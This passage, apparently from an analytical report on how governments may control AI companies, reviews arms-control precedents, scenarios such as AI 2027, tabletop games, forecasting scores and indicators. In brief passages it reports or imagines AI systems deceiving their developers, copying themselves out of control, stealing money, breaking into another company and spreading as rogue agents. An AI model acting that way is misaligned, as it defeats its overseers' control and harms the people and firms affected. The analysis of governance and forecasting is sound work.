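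Nuclear exporters succeeded with a similar approach. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using material from a reactor Canada had supplied, seven countries agreed in private on common export rules. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. But the exporters were restricting sales to others, which is easier than restricting their own leading companies.

### An incident forces emergency talks

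In a hypothetical scenario, autonomous agents spread through payment systems in Asia and Europe, and their behaviour suggests that they run on an American model. China demands that the United States make the developer switch off all its models and hand over its records. The United States replies that thieves copied the model, and asks what Chinese hackers know about the theft.

The developer could find out within hours whether the agents were running on its own servers. If they were running on a stolen copy, nobody could switch them all off, and outsiders would have to identify the model from its behaviour. The formal channel connects governments, but officials would need the developer's engineers on the call. Officials would also hesitate to share records that might reveal how their spies use the model.

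Negotiators would probably disagree most over blame, since admitting that the model was American could mean paying for the damage. The talks could also fail because one side won't take the other's call. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Engineers might also contain the agents within a week, in which case the leaders would lose interest before signing anything.

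Emergencies sometimes produce agreements. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly but gives nobody the power to shut down a reactor. A comparable AI agreement would probably require countries to report incidents without changing who makes decisions about training.

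### Rivalry and the record of arms control

There are good reasons to expect little from these negotiations. Each government thinks leading in AI could decide a war, and a secret advantage would matter more if the other side had stopped. Bessent calls American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A limit on AI would also meet more opposition at home than a limit on missiles did, because companies earn a great deal from AI, whereas nobody made much money by selling access to ballistic missiles.

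Defenders of negotiation point out that the Cold War rivals distrusted each other at least as much. In August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. In 1972 Washington and Moscow froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could count. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks despite divisions over Ukraine and Iran (Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026)).

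Private ownership need not prevent inspections either. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent years monitoring the gates of a Utah factory owned by the Hercules company. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

But the Cold War treaties mostly limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, and the 1972 freeze came when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China has not caught up in computing power, so it has reason to wait. The treaty against biological weapons is a more discouraging precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it in 1972. AI is like biology in some ways, since the same work can serve civilian and military ends and may need only small sites.

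The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most useful model because its negotiators banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left the rest for later. A similar AI agreement would start with the largest training runs and chip sales. It would still require Washington or Beijing to accept inspectors at data centres that its own armed forces use, and neither has offered to.

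## Forecasts, scenarios and simulation games, and how they have done

Since 2023, people have tried to forecast how far governments will go in their dealings with AI companies by writing scenarios with dated events, running role-playing games and, much less often, making numerical forecasts. The scenarios have the longest public record, and by December 2026 enough of their dates had passed to check some of their predictions.

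To write a scenario, a forecaster starts from assumptions, such as how fast AI improves, and works out what officials and executives would do in response. The forecaster has to explain how each step leads to the next. For example, someone who expects a president to take over a company has to say what would provoke the takeover and which legal power the president would use.

The weakness of scenarios is that each added step makes the story more convincing but less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters overlooked this. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year, and another how likely it was that this would happen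 and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In its scenario, AI improves until leading scientists and officials agree that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) is close. Then a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies, persuades Washington that start-ups cannot be left in charge. The companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions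 of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought a national AI project would probably work like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps with a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He did not expect the government to seize the companies or soldiers to run the laboratories.

His main evidence that Washington can change course quickly is Covid. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of national income. This shows that a government can impose restrictions and spend on a large scale at short notice. It is weaker evidence for a merger of competing companies, because Congress did not attempt one in 2020. Most of the emergency measures also lapsed within a few years.

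Critics disputed both the timetable and the conclusion. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind the claim that AI able to do most knowledge work was imminent. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI will matter to armies but argues that a government can remain a customer, as it is for electricity, which every tank factory needs and which private firms mostly invented and still mostly supply. The disagreement depends on whether the military value of AI is concentrated in a few models that a state could keep for itself or spread through the whole economy. There was evidence for both in 2026, when the NSA reportedly wanted Mythos for espionage, and hospitals and banks also wanted it.

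Cost would probably not prevent such a project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that by the end of 2027 a national project could carry out a training run of a size otherwise expected around 2030. The project would take a smaller share of national income each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would alone bring such runs forward by about a year. These estimates are little evidence of whether Washington will choose to start a project.

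### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed the main alternative, which they called soft nationalization, later in 2024. They expected the US government to gain control of AI companies gradually through many policy tools, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of tools, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, the government might begin by placing liaison officers in a company and end by appointing its executives. It might ask for a list of major customers, then require approval for some of them, then become the only distributor.

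They gave several reasons to doubt a full takeover. American policymakers tend to believe that competition produced the country's lead in AI. The frontier labs at Google and Meta are closely tied to businesses worth more than $1 trillion each. Above all, the government could get most of what it wants, such as keeping hacking tools away from China, without taking ownership.

The best objection is that these are obstacles in ordinary politics. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the country's survival would find the money and the legal arguments, as governments do in major wars. Defenders of the thesis reply that officials take much longer than AI researchers to come to believe this. If officials lag by three to five years, they will try the softer tools first, and whether those tools work will affect whether anybody goes further. This reply is persuasive about the early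 years, but it leaves open where the process ends.

The thesis is also hard to refute, because it has no dates and almost any intervention matches one of the thirteen sets. It would have failed if the US government had done nothing or had seized a company. Neither happened in the next two years, so the thesis deserves some credit, though less than if it had specified which tools would come first.

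### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. Its main steps involving governments are:

- Mid-2026: China's leader begins to nationalize AI research, and the best researchers gradually merge into a group led by one company.
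- Late 2026: the Pentagon quietly contracts with OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research.
- February 2027: China steals OpenBrain's best model. The president considers nationalization, but advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he adds security requirements to the contract.
- May 2027: everyone working on the models needs a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners lose their jobs, and so do people who might leak safety concerns.
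- August 2027: officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.
- October 2027: a leaked memo reveals that a model may be deceiving its developers. The government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

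The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, and humanity eventually loses control. In the other, the government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who find a safer design. In both, the company's managers share power with officials, an arrangement closest to the path in which the state operates the industry.

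The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain there that the timetable was close to what they thought was the single most likely outcome. But the authors' median dates, which they thought AI was equally likely to arrive before or after, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also acknowledged inventing details and said they were not at all confident about the type of Pentagon contract they had described.

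The politics in *AI 2027* depend heavily on OpenBrain being three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. The president has one company to protect, and that company's weaker competitors ask for regulation but don't get it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's February 2026 review of its own work, put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. When the gap is that small, a government can punish one supplier and buy from another, as the Pentagon did in 2026. The group also explained that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain because they were too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president. But in March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's first designation of Anthropic within a month.

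### Scenarios that branch

Some groups describe several futures at once so that readers do not fix on one. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues described four possible worlds for RAND, developed through discussions in which technologists, officials and scholars criticised draft scenarios. They gave the worlds no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them, but some of their general judgments were testable. They thought governments would struggle to control AI because it lacked obvious inputs to regulate and computing power was widely available. But export controls on chips, already a year old at the time, have since become one of Washington's main sources of influence.

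The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European research organisation, wrote *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. Its researchers began with 25 factors and stopped adding new events in April 2025. They sorted the results mainly by whether AI automates its own research and whether one actor or several control its development.

| Scenario | What happens between governments and companies |
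|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls by late 2026 and officials mostly lose interest; in one ending, criminals misuse free models and governments ban the largest ones in 2028 |
| Big AI | Washington restricts free models in 2027; in one ending, American companies threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its rules |
| Diplomacy | A company gives its model to the Commerce Department's testers around New Year 2027 and delays its release at their request; in one ending, a treaty of 2031 licenses developers and taxes them at 25% |
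| Arms race | In the second half of 2026 the president starts a secret project with three companies, known to only 200 people |
| Take-off | Officials join company boards in 2026 and the NSA vets staff; the companies comply because they prefer partnership to regulation |

CFG chose these stories partly to provoke thought, and ten endings are bound to include some that resemble the truth. Readers cannot get the probability of a takeover by counting the endings that contain one, because nobody has said the endings are equally likely. The stories are more useful for testing policies than as forecasts. For instance, a law requiring companies to report large training runs would help in "Diplomacy" and do little in "Plateau".

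### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise has several players instead of a single author. Each player takes a role, such as president or chief executive, and announces decisions in turns, while a facilitator decides what happens next. An opponent can raise some possibilities that a player would not have thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design Cold War games, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

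Intelligence Rising, created with help from researchers connected with Cambridge University, is the best-documented game about advanced AI. Teams play governments and technology companies, divide limited resources between research and other aims, and choose policies as AI grows more powerful. In 2024 its facilitators, drawing on 43 games over four years, reported that races between teams were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile. They also reported that the security of the models mattered a great deal.

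The designers offer the game as training for decision-makers and base their conclusions on what facilitators noticed. These observations are reasonable evidence of which problems recur, but they don't reliably show how often governments take control.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and has run more since. One player usually acts for the AI systems, which may have aims of their own. The games helped shape the scenario, so any resemblance between them is not independent confirmation. The choice of players also matters. Understanding AI, a newsletter whose author joined one of Kokotajlo's games at a conference in Berkeley, describes many of the people there as "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AI will soon match people at every mental task. Senate staff, for example, might play the president quite differently from people with that view.

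Even a careful tally would have limited value, because all 43 games share a rulebook. Suppose governments had taken control in 30 of them. Treating the games as independent would produce an estimated rate of 70%, give or take 14 percentage points, but that margin would not account for errors in the shared rules. If the rules let a president seize a company without losing any researchers, another 400 games would repeat the mistake. Players also decide in minutes, without lawyers, donors or a Senate vote, so games probably make dramatic action look easier than it is.

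The organisers of a war game can affect its result, as they did in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired general playing the enemy, sank much of the US fleet with a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and the American side won.

Games are better at finding gaps in a plan. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion about a flu pandemic that began in China. Agencies were unsure who was in charge and ran short of supplies, a few months before Covid exposed the same problems. A similar exercise on an escaped AI model could show whether the NSA, the Commerce Department or the company would act first.

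### Forecasting questions and expert surveys

Probabilities are easier to check than scenarios, but few have been published for nationalization, licensing or an AI treaty. The large surveys mostly ask about technology. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast the next year's AI progress. The 2026 version of that survey covers test scores, revenues, research speed and, closest to politics, public opinion.

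One reason for the shortage may be that political questions are hard to word. "Will the United States nationalize an AI company by 2030?" has no clear answer if the government buys 10% of one, or gets a veto over releases with a golden share. A better question would be whether the federal government will hold more than half the votes in any company that has trained one of the ten most capable models. That has a definite answer, but it would not cover a government that controls releases through informal requests. Forecasting that kind of control would require a separate question, such as whether an American company will withhold a finished model for 90 days because officials asked it to.

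Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, the expected score is 0.21. Saying 90% instead worsens it to 0.25, because the larger penalty when the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gain when it does.

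In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The penalty on that question would be harsh, with the two groups scoring 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

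The Brier score is much less informative about rare events. If no government seizes an AI company in a given year, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 3% scores 0.0009. It would take hundreds of such questions to tell which forecaster was better, and there are only a few frontier companies to ask about. Nobody can score forecasts for 2036 until then either, so a forecaster's record has to come from easier questions that resolve sooner.

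### How small yearly chances add up

Events that are unlikely in any one year can be fairly likely over a decade. If nationalization has the same chance *p* each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A yearly chance of 1% gives about 10%, and 5% gives about 40%. Somebody who would say every year that nationalization is "not going to happen this year" may still be accepting a substantial chance of it by 2036.

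The formula assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. A forecaster might instead think it equally likely to be 10% or, if American politics rules out a takeover, zero. The average is still 5% a year, but the ten-year chance is half of 65%, or about 33%. This uncertainty lowers the ten-year chance because extending the period adds nothing if the yearly chance is zero.

A takeover might also be temporary. The US government returned the railways about 26 months after seizing them in 1917. The chance that it takes over an AI company before 2036 is therefore higher than the chance that it still controls one at the end of 2036.

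### The predictions against events

The table compares predictions from 2023 to 2025 with events up to December 2026. It includes only a selection of predictions, so the share that were correct does not measure overall accuracy. The CFG events come from scenarios that its researchers did not claim would happen.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: Washington's mood turns sombre around 2026–27 | Hacking models and findings on encryption alarmed officials | Too vague to judge |
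| Situational Awareness: the companies merge into a government project by 2027–28, with trillions from Congress | No merger and no such spending | Not yet due, little sign of it |
| Cheng and Katzke: control grows through many tools, without ownership | Export controls, requests, testing and a blacklisting | Right so far, but undated |
| Cheng and Katzke: Washington will not slow frontier AI unless rivals such as China agree to | It delayed releases and reportedly paused cryptography research, but stopped no known training run | Partly right |
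| Pavel and colleagues: China is highly unlikely to produce a major new advance | Some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind | Too vague to judge |
| AI 2027: China begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 | Founders still controlled DeepSeek and Moonshot | Wrong |
| AI 2027: the Pentagon contracts with the leading company in late 2026 | It signed agreements with four companies in summer 2025 | Right, over a year early |
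| CFG: progress stalls by late 2026 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | Wrong |
| CFG: a company delays a release at officials' request in early 2027 | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | Right, about half a year early |
| CFG: a model copies itself out of its developer's control and steals money online in late 2027 | OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, in summer 2026 | A different incident, but a similar loss of control over a year earlier |
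| CFG: a secret government project begins in 2026 | None is publicly known | Impossible to judge |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been examined most closely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, finds that most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by 21 May 2026. He had expected models to improve by reasoning for longer before answering, and OpenAI released such a model within months. He had also expected a shortage of electricity to limit data centres more than a shortage of chips. His political forecasts did much worse. The coalition of democracies he expected had not formed, and Washington had loosened its chip controls rather than tightening them.

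That verdict came twelve days before Trump signed his order on frontier models and three weeks before the Commerce Department restricted Fable. Both actions moved policy somewhat closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted, and the essay itself calls its political verdict provisional. By August a model had hacked outside systems on its own, almost exactly the kind of shock he thought would lead to a national project, but the result was an accord under which the companies mostly police themselves.

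The scenario writers also missed much of what made 2026 unusual. They generally treated the government as a single actor pursuing national security. None of the scenarios in the table includes the Pentagon blacklisting a company over its contract terms while another part of the government seeks that company's best model. None includes a president who wants shares in AI companies because the investment might be profitable.

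### Whether errors about capability carry over to politics

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

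Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. People who took the survey about 2025 expected the best score on a programming test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. In February, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Almost none of the graded predictions concerned politics, because the governments in the scenario do little before 2026.

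The group's own forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors named 2027 as the likely year for AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the contributor who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In the same update, the contributors gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, which is relevant but a narrow basis for such a large change.

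The record does not show that forecasters who underestimated the technology also underestimated how far governments would go. Aschenbrenner was unusually good on technology but expected Washington to do far more than it had by late 2026. Progress in AI results from thousands of engineers and enormous spending, which tend to produce fairly smooth trends. A political decision can depend on one person's mood, as when Trump refused to sign the first draft of the June order.

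Several events in the table came earlier than the scenario writers had imagined, probably because capable hacking models also arrived early. The government's response was usually milder than in the scenarios. A forecaster might therefore expect interventions to come sooner and be less drastic than the scenarios suggest, though a handful of events from a single presidency is weak evidence for such a rule.

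Political forecasts can also succeed. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an account of the next five years that predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, which the US government imposed in October 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that account "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The post's writer helped write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral critic, but the prediction about chips was specific and correct.

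Forecasts may also change what they predict. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. By then the AI Futures Project was also publishing proposals for regulation. If officials avoid a disaster because they read about it, the scenario will look wrong even though it helped prevent the disaster. The scenario will seem more accurate than it was if they start a national project because they read that one was inevitable.

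A forecaster can estimate capability and politics separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that very advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and that a national project by 2036 has a 25% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a project is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%. If news from the laboratories raises the 60% to 90%, the total rises only to 23%. If the forecaster instead doubles the chance that Washington responds to advanced AI with a national project, from 25% to 50%, the total rises to 32%. On these numbers, the judgment about Washington matters more than a large change in AI timelines, yet forecasters have published far more about the timelines.

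## Indicators that separate one path from another

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely on one path than on another. Forecasters can judge Washington better if they decide in advance which events would change their minds, because otherwise they can fit almost any news to the story they already believe. Intelligence analysts have long kept lists of such events, and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* made the technique part of the agency's official guidance. An online summary, *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, explains that analysts write a separate list of expected events for each hypothesis and review the lists regularly. This can make arguments less personal, because people who disagree about the outcome may still agree on what would count as evidence.

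There is little evidence that the method works, though it sounds sensible. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator is public, so anyone can check it, and has a date, so people do not argue for years about whether it has happened. It is hard to fake, usually because producing it requires someone to give something up. It comes early enough to be useful. The seizure of a company would be conclusive evidence of state control, but it would come too late to help forecast that outcome. A good indicator is also much more likely on one path than on the others.

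Forecasters can easily neglect the last test. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for analysts, offers a simple way to apply it. The analyst writes the scenarios across the top of a table and the possible indicators down the side, rates how likely each indicator is in each scenario, and drops those with few "unlikely" ratings. A law requiring companies to report large training runs would fail the test because a regulator, a state owner and an international inspectorate all need such reports, and companies could file them and still make every decision themselves.

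The tests often conflict, because early signs tend to be easy to produce and so are weak evidence. A bill is public and dated from the day its sponsors introduce it, but only a few per cent of bills in Congress become law. A president's signature is much stronger evidence but comes much later.

Pherson Associates also warn that the people being watched learn the indicators and adapt. An administration that knows its critics are looking for "licensing" can avoid the word, and a company that holds back a model at officials' request can call the delay a staged launch. The number of days between the first limited release and the public one is harder to disguise.

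### Speeches, communiqués and the word "voluntary"

In March 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. The remark barely changes the odds, because a chief executive would probably say the same to reassure nervous investors even if it were false. By July, Altman was floating his own plan for public shareholdings. President Trump's statements are no more reliable, since he changed his mind over the June order. A written request from him to Congress for a specific power would be better evidence, because opponents could hold him to it.

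Summit communiqués are weak indicators because governments choose wording that every side can sign. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, the American Treasury Secretary described an agreement on military AI that the official Chinese account did not mention. A communiqué that named the data centres foreign inspectors could visit would deserve much more attention.

Officials call a scheme "voluntary" both when companies are free to refuse and when refusing would hurt them. The word is slight evidence that no statute requires the scheme, but it doesn't show whether companies decide for themselves or officials direct them informally. That was the most important distinction in the United States in late 2026. The Cairo Review noted reports in June that several AI executives already believed the government expected early access and constant consultation around major launches, whatever the order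 said. The best way to tell is to see what happens to a company that refuses.

### Lists that analysts have published

The Cairo Review has published the fullest list for this subject. It expects American control to grow in three stages:

- Visibility: companies must report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, submit to evaluations and meet security requirements.
- Conditional permission: officials get access to training runs, restrict some launches to approved users, limit the release of model weights and have a say over dangerous hacking or biological capabilities.
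- Operational integration: companies do classified development at secure sites, the armed forces depend on them, and the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

It expects full nationalization to become a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis intervenes.

Events in 2026 did not follow this order. By December no federal law required companies to report on their frontier models, so even the first stage was incomplete. But officials had already restricted launches, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA. The stages are useful as a list of things to look for, but not for judging how near the last one is. They also measure how much control the state has, but are little help in identifying who exercises it. For example, officials could restrict launches to approved users under a statute or by telephoning a company.

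The Cairo Review lists four events that could lead to stricter American control, but they have a similar problem. In one, officials learn about a large training run too late, and they might never admit this publicly.

Besides war and a company that resists guidance, the Cairo Review lists other conditions that could lead China to nationalize its AI companies. One is a serious incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the spread of politically sensitive information that regulators cannot contain. Another is that Chinese companies come to depend on foreign data centres or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable. Perhaps the most important, according to the Review, is evidence that American companies have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. Mythos arguably met the first half of that condition, and Beijing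 responded by discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models, so a single condition does not seem to be enough to bring about nationalization.

Other analysts suggest indicators without listing them. If Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* is right that the government mainly wants control over security uses and China's access, a veto over an office assistant would be a stronger sign of full state control than another veto over a hacking model. CFG's scenarios are based on two factors, automated research and the dominance of one developer. Both are worth watching because they could change before any official acts, but neither shows what officials would do.

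### Twelve indicators and their readings

The table covers all five paths. Several indicators favour different paths depending on the result.

| Indicator | Path it favours | Where to look | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency gets statutory power to block a release | Statute | Congress.gov; the EU's Official Journal | United States: bills only. EU: yes, for its own market |
| Budgets and staff of testing bodies grow | Statute, if the body also has legal powers | Spending bills; agency reports | The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in August |
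| A company withholds a finished model for 90 days at officials' request | Informal direction | Company announcements; press reports | None known; GPT-5.6 waited about 12 days |
| A company refuses a request | Company if nothing follows; informal direction if officials punish it | Lawsuits; contract notices | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over contract terms; no known refusal to delay a launch |
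| A court rules on compulsion | Company if the government loses; informal direction if it wins | Court dockets | Split; no ruling on forced retraining |
| A president revokes the June 2026 order and does not replace it | Company | Federal Register | The order is in force |
| Researchers must have security clearances for ordinary model training | State owner or operator | Federal rules; job advertisements | Reportedly under consideration for cryptography only |
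| The government signs a purchase of shares with votes or a veto over releases | State owner or operator | Stock market filings | None |
| Serving officials join company boards | State owner or operator | Annual shareholder documents | None known at the leading American companies |
| The government provides a large share of revenue | State owner or operator, or informal direction | Company accounts; federal spending records | Apparently well under 1% at OpenAI |
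| Officials use the Defense Production Act to divert chips to a government programme | State owner or operator | Federal Register; suppliers' filings | Not used |
| A treaty gives foreign inspectors access to data centres | International body | Treaty text; Senate records | None; only an incident channel and talks |

Most of these readings fit informal direction or company control, and the strongest signs of state ownership and an international body are missing. This is only moderate evidence about 2036, because several of the missing signs would probably appear late even on a path to state ownership or an international body.

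The revenue figure is a rough estimate. ML Strategies lists the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts from 2025. Even if the Pentagon spent all of one contract in a single year, it would equal 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Classified contracts could raise the share. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government. An AI company that relied on the government for anywhere near that share of its sales could hardly refuse a request, whoever owned its shares.

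A former official on a company's board is weak evidence of government control. The Cairo Review mentions a former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board. Such a person has useful contacts but takes no orders from the government, and companies on any of the five paths might want one. A serving official with a vote would be much stronger evidence. Similarly, a share purchase counts only if it gives the government some power over releases, which its stake in Intel would not have done. A share deal would have a clear date, since a listed American company generally has four business days to disclose a major agreement.

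The best evidence for the company path would be a company refusing an informal government request to delay a launch, releasing the model on time, and keeping its contracts and export permissions for a year. That would suggest informal direction is much weaker than it looked in 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which jhallard described as an opening volley, was about how a customer could use a model, not when a company could release one.

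The statutory indicator changed several times in the autumn. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Who was negotiating mattered more than the number of bills. Stan reported that the Senate bill to block unsafe models came from talks between majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune and Cruz had considerable control over whether it reached a vote.

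Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner. The Democrats' victory in November made a law more likely but did not produce one.

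### An illustrative update with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much an event should change a forecast. The forecaster multiplies each path's starting chance by the chance that the event would happen on that path, then divides each result by their total so that the new chances add up to 100%.

Suppose that by the end of 2028 Congress gives an agency the power to block releases. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

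| Path in 2036 | Starting chance | Chance of the law on this path | Product | New chance | New chance if the 15% were 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 4% | 3% |
| Informal direction | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 15% | 33% |
| Statute | 30% | 60% | 18% | 62% | 49% |
| State owner or operator | 10% | 30% | 3% | 10% | 8% |
| International body | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 9% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 29.25% | 100% | 100% |

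An event raises a path's chance only if it is more likely on that path than overall. If Congress passes the law by the end of 2028, the chance of the statutory path roughly doubles, because the law is 60% likely by then on that path and 29% likely overall. Its chance on that path is well below 100% because Congress could also pass it later. The chance of state ownership stays at about 10%, because the law is about as likely on that path (30%) as it is overall.

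The last column shows how much the results depend on the estimated chance of the law passing on the informal path. Officials who prefer informal methods might accept a law they rarely intend to use, because it makes their informal requests more persuasive. If that chance is 40% instead of 15%, the informal path ends at 33%, slightly higher than it started, and the statutory path rises only to 49%. Two people can therefore agree on the starting chances, see the same law pass and still reach quite different conclusions, so it would be more useful for them to discuss the 15% estimate than their final answers.

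The details of the law would help settle that argument. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let a judge in Washington stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A law that gives officials a power they can almost never use is nearly as likely on the informal path as on the statutory one. If the agency could act on its own assessment and had the staff to make one, the original 15% would be more reasonable.

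If 2028 ends without a law, the probability of the statutory path falls from 30% to 17% and that of the company path rises from 25% to 34%, based on the same numbers. These changes are smaller than those a law would have caused, because the forecaster already put the chance that Congress would not act in time at 71%.

### How indicators can mislead

**Several indicators with one cause.** A single law could give an agency the power to block releases, increase its budget and require companies to cooperate with its testers. A forecaster who updates separately on each would count the same law three times. In the example, the law is four times as likely on the statutory path as on the informal one. If the two paths started out equally likely and were the only possibilities, the law would put the statutory path at 80%. Treating the agency's new budget as independent evidence of the same strength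 would wrongly raise that to 94%.

According to The Cairo Review, Mythos was the main reason frontier AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping met in May. It also helped prompt the June order and the later restrictions on access. These events are partly the effects of one model, though they look like a broad trend towards state control.

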